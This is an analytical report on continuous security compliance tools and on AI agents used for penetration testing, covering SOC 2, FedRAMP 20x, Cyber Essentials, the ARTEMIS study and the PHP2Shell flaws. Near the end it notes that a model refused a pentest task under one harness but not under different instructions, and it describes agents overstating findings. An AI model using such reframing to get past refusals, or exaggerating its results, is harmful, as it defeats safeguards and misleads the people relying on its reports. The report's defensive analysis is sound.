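One remedy is to send an alert only after two failures in a row. With hourly checks and independent errors, this cuts false alarms from 24 a day to about one every four days, and a real failure still triggers an alert after 90 minutes on average. Hourly checks then produce fewer false alarms than a single daily check and detect failures sooner, which is probably the best reason to run them. The remedy doesn't help with persistent errors, such as Sprinto repeatedly flagging WarpBuild's automatic changes as unreviewed, because someone has to correct the rule that causes them.

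The supplier also needs someone to respond when a check fails. If one fails at 7 p.m. on Friday and the only administrator reads the alert at 9 a.m. on Monday, the fault has been open for at least 62 hours, however often the check runs. Some of the organisations that Ipsos interviewed pay an outside security company to watch their systems 24 hours a day, but many 20-person companies would find that expensive.

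If a company ignores an alert, an auditor can also see how long the failure stayed open, because the platform keeps a dated record of it. This should push companies to fix failures, but it may also tempt some to loosen a check or exclude a repository that keeps failing it.

### Letting an agent make the repair

Carhart wants security software to "act as risk changes". Comp AI's software currently prompts the user to acknowledge a cloud repair before it runs the commands. Once checks run daily, most of the remaining delay is the time people take to respond, so removing the acknowledgment could cut the exposure from days to minutes.

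Automatic repair would also turn false alarms into unnecessary changes. With 365 false alarms and five real failures a year, it is worthwhile only if a wrong change does, on average, less than 1/73 as much harm as a late repair. Switching on a screen lock that was already on does no harm, so an agent can do it automatically. A wrong access rule on the live database could stop the hospital's appointments for a morning, so a person should check that change first.

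Automatic repairs can also conflict with the supplier's own controls. The supplier has promised that a second engineer approves every change before release. If that promise covers cloud settings, an agent that rewrites an access rule on its own breaks it. The supplier could approve certain repairs in advance, such as closing any storage folder that becomes public unless it is on a list of exceptions. The agent would then carry out a decision that people had already made and recorded.

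An agent with these powers would itself be an example of what Carhart warns about, because it can change permissions in live systems and the company may well install it after an audit. It needs an owner, limited access and a log of its actions. Mariano Fuentes describes software that can "execute and verify" security work. If the same model does both, it may repeat a mistake about a setting when checking its own repair, so separate, ordinary code should read the setting afterwards.

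### Who accepts continuous evidence

The hospital will probably keep asking for a SOC 2 report, but continuous records can improve it. An auditor checking whether branch protection stayed on for six months learns much more from about 180 daily results than from one screenshot, though somebody still has to confirm that the check covered the right repositories.

Many buyers don't seem ready to follow a supplier's security day by day. A hospital that has no time to read an annual report, for example, is unlikely to monitor a dashboard. In the UK survey, only 28% of businesses and 26% of charities had formally assessed their suppliers' security in the previous 12 months.

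The US government has gone further than most buyers toward checking controls all year. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves cloud services for federal agencies, and in 2025 it began testing a faster process called 20x, built around automated evidence. Its director, Waterman, and chief of staff, Hoesing, say in Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust* that they want to move from assessing security at a single point in time to ongoing assurance.

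20x is no longer only a pilot. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), applications opened on 3 August for Class A, the entry level, and on 31 August for Classes B and C. The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, and FedRAMP will stop taking new applications under the older process, Rev5, after 11 June 2027.

Class C is closest to the old "moderate" level. FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each Key Security Indicator, a statement about the service's security that the provider has to demonstrate. When a provider applies, it must have validated the information within the previous 7 days, and a recognised independent assessor must have completed an assessment within the previous 3 months. If the assessment is between 3 and 9 months old, the assessor only has to review what has changed since.

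Requiring two methods is a good idea if they fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of failures would both miss only 4%. But if both use the same incomplete list of repositories, they will overlook the same eleven. The rules also keep the provider responsible for the accuracy of its evidence when an outside tool supplies it, so a Comp AI customer couldn't blame the platform for a false pass. In a draft from the pilot, FedRAMP also addressed ignored alerts by telling providers to treat failed validations as vulnerabilities.

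20x, the programme that relies most on automated evidence, still requires independent assessment. From 1 January 2027, an annual independent assessment must cover every Key Security Indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). Class A builds on an existing outside assessment, and the first kind FedRAMP accepts is a SOC 2 Type II report.

Few companies have completed the full process so far. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to do so for Class C. Since 21 October, the Marketplace, where agencies look up approved services, has labelled certifications from the pilot separately, according to FedRAMP's change log (2026). In October, FedRAMP was still consulting on pilot requirements for Class D, the highest level. The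 hospital's supplier would need FedRAMP certification only if it sold to a federal agency, such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs its own hospitals.

### Certification and insurance claims

Finding a failed control sooner protects patients only if the control prevents breaches when it works. Some of the best-known public statistics on this come from Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme launched in 2014. It certifies organisations that have the five technical controls in the UK survey. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies the answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems.

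When Marl International, a lighting manufacturer in Cumbria, did its self-assessment, it thought it already met about 90% of the requirements. The outside assessor for the Plus certificate later found faults the company had missed.

Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. The evaluation did not measure whether certified organisations had fewer breaches, because successful attacks may be rare and organisations may not admit to them. Among 315 users asked whether incidents had fallen since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, 8% said yes, 35% said no and 57% couldn't tell.

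The evaluation also cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues, in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. This is good evidence that the controls can work when a company applies them, but it doesn't show how often certified companies apply them fully or whether attackers then find another way in.

Insurance data come closer to measuring breaches. Pye Tait Consulting report that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organisations with the same insurance policy but no certificate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later gave a figure of 92%, which came from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification. The cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, quoted it as proof that the scheme was working.

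Careful companies are more likely to get certified, so certified companies can make fewer claims even if certification has no effect. Suppose that, certified or not, careful companies make 2 claims a year per 1,000 and careless ones make 20. If 90% of certified companies are careful and only 10% of the others are, the certified group makes 3.8 claims per 1,000, which is 79% fewer than the 18.2 made by the rest.

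Those are extreme assumptions, and a 92% gap would need even stronger ones. Even if every certified company in the example were careful, the gap would be only 89%. So certification, or the work that companies do to get it, probably prevents some claims. But selection could still explain much of the gap. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024 (just over 31,000 of more than 5 million). Scheme users told the evaluators that they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluators suspected that users may already be more security-minded, or may be overconfident about what they would have done.

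The insurance may distort the comparison. Certified organisations with turnover under £20 million can get the policy at no extra cost, but it covers only £25,000. Some already hold larger policies and would presumably claim on those, and others may forget they have the free one, so their breaches wouldn't appear in the figures.

Two other findings suggest that the selection problem may be smaller than it looks. Most organisations gave reactive reasons for certifying, such as a customer's demand or a government contract, and a company that certifies because it has to isn't necessarily a careful one. Incidents also prompt companies to improve. In the longitudinal survey, the percentage of organisations that gained the full set of five controls was 1.1 times the percentage that lost it when there had been no earlier incident, and 2.5 times when there had been a harmful one. Of the organisations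 with a harmful incident at the first interview, 57% reported one at the second, compared with 16% of those with none at the first. Some of the organisations with good controls are therefore ones that attackers had already hit, which makes the controls look less effective than they are.

A stronger study would follow organisations from before certification until a year or more afterwards. Ideally, it would compare two groups of similar suppliers, those whose contracts required certification and those whose contracts didn't. Pye Tait Consulting considered a before-and-after design but chose a comparison group, partly because that was quicker.

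None of these figures is about SOC 2. Cyber Essentials requires the same five controls for everyone, while a company getting a SOC 2 report chooses its own, so the report's effect on breaches probably varies much more between companies.

### Which controls go with fewer breaches

Marsh McLennan (2023), whose businesses include a large insurance broker, studied individual controls by matching companies' answers to its security questionnaire with their insurance claims. Automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and operating systems, had the strongest association with fewer incidents. Companies that used it were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Those that installed urgent software updates across the company within seven days had half the risk, but only 24% of companies did so.

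The second round covered thousands of organisations and produced smaller numbers. It included endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches computers for signs of an attack. These are the associations in Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025):

| Practice | Associated difference in risk |
|---|---|
| Regular rehearsals for a breach | 13% lower |
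| Each extra 25% of computers with EDR | 10% lower |
| Login protection that resists phishing, compared with protection that doesn't | 9% lower |

If the 10% steps multiply, a company with EDR on every computer would have about 34% less risk than one with none. Coverage also matters for multi-factor login. In the 2023 study, it was linked to lower risk only when companies required it for all critical data, remote logins and administrator accounts. Those companies' risk was 1.4 times lower. A company that turns it on for only a few accounts can tick the same box on a form but get little protection. This is another reason for Comp AI's customers to compare the list of monitored laptops with the list of staff.

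These are correlations, so the controls may not have caused the reductions. Rehearsals prepare staff to respond after a break-in, yet they were associated with a larger reduction than phishing-resistant login, which is meant to keep attackers out. Rehearsals may help staff stop an intrusion before it becomes a claim, and Marsh McLennan argue that planning encourages investment in other controls. Companies that rehearse are probably also more careful about everything. The companies answered the questionnaires themselves, and a company that wants insurance has a reason to describe itself favourably.

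The study also offers some support for automatic action. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), automated updates stood out for reducing risk, and companies that let EDR software block attacks had fewer breaches than those that used it without blocking. Automated updates and blocking are both more predictable than a model drafting new commands for one company's cloud account. Software makers normally test an update before releasing it to thousands of customers, so the result is stronger evidence for routine repairs than for the agent Carhart describes.

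Comp AI's four documented laptop checks overlap only slightly with the controls near the top of these lists. Disk encryption protects patient records if somebody steals a laptop, but does little against an attacker who gets in over the internet. Passing the antivirus check doesn't show that the company has EDR. None of the four checks covers whether the laptop has the latest security updates, so the supplier would have to check that some other way.

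## AI agents that test a customer's defences

Even if every laptop is up to date and every setting is correct, the hospital's supplier may have made a mistake in its own code. Suppose an error lets a receptionist at one clinic open another clinic's appointments. Continuous checks of settings would pass because no setting is wrong. A vulnerability scan, which compares a system with a catalogue of known weaknesses, might flag an outdated component but would probably miss an error that exists only in this supplier's code. A penetration tester would log in as the receptionist, try to open the other clinic's appointments and report how they did it. According to Comp AI's *SOC 2 Penetration Testing Requirements (2025 Guide)*, testers also combine several small weaknesses into one serious break-in, which automated tools alone don't do.

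SOC 2 does not explicitly require a penetration test, as Comp AI acknowledges in the guide. But a company has to identify and address its security risks, and a test is a convenient way to show an auditor that it has looked for them. Comp AI says most auditors expect some security testing, normally once a year. They want the test report, proof that the company fixed the serious findings, and a written reason for any it left alone. Comp AI therefore recommends finishing the test at least 4 to 6 weeks before the audit. The hospital has a simpler reason to ask for a test, because its patients' names will be in the product and a SOC 2 report is mainly about the company rather than the product.

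### What Comp AI sells now

On its home page, Comp AI advertises agents that "probe your code, APIs, and infrastructure" and produce audit-ready reports. *About Penetration Tests*, in Comp AI's user manual, describes a narrower product, a one-time test from outside. The customer enters a web address, can add a code repository for context, pays, and later downloads a report. Such a test can examine whatever the customer exposes to the internet, but not how far an intruder with a stolen staff laptop could get. The manual's troubleshooting notes mention "provider execution", which may mean that another company's service runs the tests.

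Comp AI says the Series A will pay for continuous "security testing across applications and infrastructure". Carhart wants the platform to find risks, confirm them and act on them in real time. This would be very different from a one-time test that a customer orders and pays for.

Comp AI does not appear to have published a false-alarm rate or any flaws found by its agents and confirmed by outsiders. It also hasn't said which models do the testing or whether a person reads the report before the customer does. Customers' results are confidential, but Comp AI could run its agents on open-source software, report any flaws to the maintainers and publish the results once the flaws are fixed.

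Customers can dispute a finding, either as a false positive or as a real flaw they won't fix. Both require a written reason of at least 20 characters, and both remove the finding from the headline totals. Comp AI says the totals then reflect the findings the customer still considers real, but a customer who chooses "Won't fix" has agreed that the flaw is real. If a customer declined to fix its only critical flaw, the top of the page would show zero critical findings. The finding stays in the list below, and the reason goes into a log.

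Comp AI tells customers that an auditor will read these reasons, but its built-in Auditor role can't access penetration tests, so the customer has to download the PDF and send it to the auditor. An auditor should ask for the disputed findings as well.

### How an agent runs a test

The supplier and the tester first agree which addresses the agent may test, which accounts it may use, when it may work and what it must not do. The agent then lists the pages, interfaces and software it can see. It uses this list to guess at possible weaknesses, for example that a login from clinic A might open records at clinic B, and tests these guesses one at a time or in parallel.

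ARTEMIS, a research system from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI, divides this work among several models. A supervisor keeps the task list and hands each promising lead to a sub-agent with instructions written for that task. In one experiment, as many as eight sub-agents worked at once. A triage module then checks that each finding is relevant and reproducible.

Agents have tended to go wrong when confirming that a flaw is real. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, gave agents web security challenges in which a hidden piece of text, called a flag, proved that a break-in had worked. According to its *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models from mid to late 2025 tended to report false positives and exaggerate their severity when they lacked such a clear sign of success. A real appointment system has no flag, but the supplier can create one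 by adding an invented patient to clinic B's records. The flaw is real if the agent returns that patient's name while logged in as clinic A.

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells a test that confirms suspected flaws by exploiting them, then lists the steps it used and proposes a fix. The customer's engineers repair the flaw, and the agent tests again. The agent should repeat the original steps and then try variations, since a hasty repair may block only one route of attack. Before a retest, Comp AI gives the agent the customer's explanations of earlier findings. This can prevent repeated false alarms, but a confident, wrong explanation might mislead the agent. Comp AI says the agent still re-examines those findings and may report them again.

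### Agents against human testers

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most realistic comparisons so far. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. They also ran two versions of an AI agent, ARTEMIS, on the same network for 16 hours and counted only the first ten hours. One version used GPT-5 throughout, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

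| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 (97%) | About $60, from the average US salary |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 (82%) | $59 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 (55%) | $18 |

The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. The GPT-5 version beat five of them. The researchers also tried six existing agent systems, which did much worse. Three found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early.

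These rankings depend on how the researchers scored the findings. Each finding earned between 1 point (informational) and 8 points (critical) for severity, plus points for technical difficulty. For difficulty, a tester who exploited a flaw got D + E points, where D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E is the difficulty of exploiting it. A tester who only verified the flaw got D − 0.2E. With D = 4 and E = 5, a critical flaw would be worth 17 points if exploited and 11 if only verified. The hospital would care more about severity than difficulty, but on severity alone the mixed version would still have come second. The formula doesn't deduct points for false findings, so a customer who has to check every report might rank the agents lower.

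The mixed version, which came second, cost almost as much per hour as a person. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, but five of its 11 reports were wrong. Over the ten hours, each valid finding works out at about $30 for the GPT-5 version, $66 for the mixed version and $87 for a person. However, a researcher watched the agents the whole time. If the researcher's time also cost $60 an hour, each valid finding would cost about $130 with either version, more than with a person. The saving therefore depends on whether a company is willing to run the agent unsupervised.

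Customers pay much more than the tester's salary. Comp AI puts a typical test at $5,000 to $50,000. Aikido, a rival seller of agent-run tests, advertises a basic one from $960 and charges nothing for a standard or advanced test that finds no valid flaw. The offer is fair if the agents are good, but it also gives Aikido a reason to report trivial flaws.

ARTEMIS missed some flaws that people found. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a remote-control page that needed a mouse and a screen. ARTEMIS, which worked through text commands, reported minor faults on the same page and moved on. It also mistook a failed login for a successful one because the server returned "OK" while sending it back to the login page. Working in text helped ARTEMIS on an older server whose page would not load in modern browsers, where both versions of ARTEMIS got in after the people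 gave up.

The agent also missed a flaw in a university web application that let outsiders extract users' login details by sending database commands. The hospital's supplier faces a similar danger with the appointment form that could leak patient records. When the researchers retested the GPT-5 version with hints, it found this flaw only with the most detailed one. It found each of the four retried flaws at least once, so Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent's difficulty was recognising where to look.

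Ten hours is short for a test that normally takes one to two weeks, and people might have found more with the extra time. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that its defences would otherwise have blocked. Two runs of ARTEMIS are too few to show how much its results vary. The models are also old. Agents in late 2026 handle web pages much better, so the remote-control miss in particular is a poor guide to what they can do.

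### Better exploits and fewer false alarms

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to selected organisations in April 2026, was a clear advance on the models in that study. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes discovering a flaw from developing an exploit, which is a working way to use that flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

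The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. In one simulated network, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it.

The gain in discovery is harder to measure. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Palo Alto Networks, which took part, said frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but it sells security products and had early access to the model.

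Mythos Preview found much less in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. It reported one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Only one in five findings was valid, but the maintainers thought there were few false positives. Curl is among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there was little left to find. In code with 50 undiscovered flaws, a tester that found them all and raised four false alarms would be right 93% of the time. A percentage of valid findings is therefore hard to interpret unless the seller also describes what it tested.

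Epoch AI thinks the model raises few false alarms partly because it is better at developing exploits. An agent can confirm that a suspicious line of code is dangerous by using it to break in. Fewer false alarms would help a small supplier more than a longer list of findings, because someone at the company has to check each finding.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In August 2026, during an audit that OpenAI paid for, the security firm Calif found a way to run code on servers that use PHP, with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later with models from Google and OpenAI. PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October.

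*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. Calif has since used AI to build working exploits. Companies often postpone a repair because a flaw looks too hard to exploit, but that judgement now goes out of date much faster. A supplier that decides not to fix such a flaw therefore has good reason to check it again within months.

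OpenAI presents the case as proof that AI can help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Calif was more cautious. It said that its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. Calif also used only models anybody could get, so a skilled attacker could have done the same.

According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the fix for the flaw changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. A small group kept the flaw secret for about ten weeks while it prepared. Details leaked a day before the release, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own exploit. The EU's cyber agency and Britain's NCSC advised organisations to take systems offline.

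The first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, three days before the leak Pearlman describes, and mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP, but according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the feared wave of break-ins had not arrived by late October. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The low number of attacks isn't enough to tell, because sites may have prevented attacks by going offline or updating quickly.

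Two days after the emergency release, PHP warned of another flaw. It affected only unusual configurations, so the project recommended switching off a feature instead of rushing out a fix, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Companies with PHP websites had to read that warning too and work out whether it applied to them.

An annual test in March would not have protected the hospital's supplier in October. More frequent tests might not have either, because an agent that starts from the supplier's web address is unlikely to discover a flaw in PHP itself that had survived for more than a decade. On 21 October, the supplier needed a list of every server running PHP, an engineer to update them that day, and a quick test, which agents could do well, to confirm that the update had worked.

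Agents can also find flaws faster than engineers can fix them. If agents confirm ten flaws a week and the supplier's engineers can fix six, 52 will be waiting after three months. If the agents were as accurate as the GPT-5 version in the ARTEMIS study, they would also report about eight false flaws for every ten real ones. Checking the false ones at two hours each would take 16 hours a week that the engineers could have spent on repairs.

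### Permission and damage

Lin and colleagues warn that penetration testing can do harm, because scanning a large network can slow it down like a deliberate attack, some tests alter or delete stored data, and a successful exploit may expose confidential records. Any of these could lead to lost appointments at the hospital. A researcher watched each agent while someone from the university's IT department watched the network. The researchers could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its connection, but they never had to because no agent left the agreed scope.

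By default, Aikido stops once it has verified a finding and goes further only if the customer chooses. Stopping there limits the damage from testing, but the customer doesn't learn how far an intruder could get. In the ARTEMIS study, the best human testers were better than the agent at using one break-in to reach the next machine.

Comp AI suggests starting with a staging system (a copy that customers don't use) or something similar to the live system, which is sensible for patient data. But it also warns in its guide against testing only the staging copy when the audit covers the live system. The supplier can reduce this conflict by giving the copy the same code and settings as the live system, filling it with invented patients, and then running a short, restricted test on the live system at a quiet hour.

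These tests need permission first, since breaking into a system without it is generally a crime. The supplier can authorise tests of its own software, but it can't give permission on behalf of the hospital or another company whose service it uses. Comp AI's *Create penetration test*, a reference page for programmers, refers to an "approved target" without explaining who approves it or how Comp AI checks that the customer controls the address, which a customer could easily mistype.

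A model's refusals are a weak safeguard. Claude Code refused the task in the ARTEMIS study, but ARTEMIS ran the same Claude model with different instructions and the model did not refuse. A seller of automated tests therefore needs proof that the customer owns the website, such as a code the customer places on it, and a technical limit that stops the agent from reaching any other address.

### Whether a person has to do the test

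SOC 2 doesn't explicitly require a penetration test, so it has no rule that a human must perform one. Whether a test by an AI agent is accepted depends on the auditor and the customer. Aikido says auditors used to reject automated results because the old tools did little more than scan, but now regularly accept tests by AI agents. Aikido benefits if buyers believe this, but its reasoning is fair, because an agent that explores an application and proves its findings does much more than a scan.

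Comp AI's published advice fits poorly with its own product. Its 2025 guide defines penetration testing as work by "human testers who think like attackers" and advises readers to look for testers with professional qualifications. It also warns that the cheapest test often provides the least value. The guide may predate the agents, but it is still on the website, and a sceptical auditor could quote it.

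The guide also says the tester should be independent of the SOC 2 auditor. This independence is harder to achieve when Comp AI's agents run the test and Comp AI also sends clients to the auditor.

Some security firms combine agents with human testers. Rapid7 gives its agents the repetitive work, such as mapping systems and documenting findings, and leaves people to decide what to test next and how much a flaw matters to the business. For the appointment software, an agent could test every new release, and a person could spend a few days each year looking for the kinds of flaws agents have tended to miss. The supplier should get the hospital and the auditor to agree to this in writing before paying for any tests. If either insists on a named human tester, the supplier will have to buy a second, more expensive report in addition to the $960 one.
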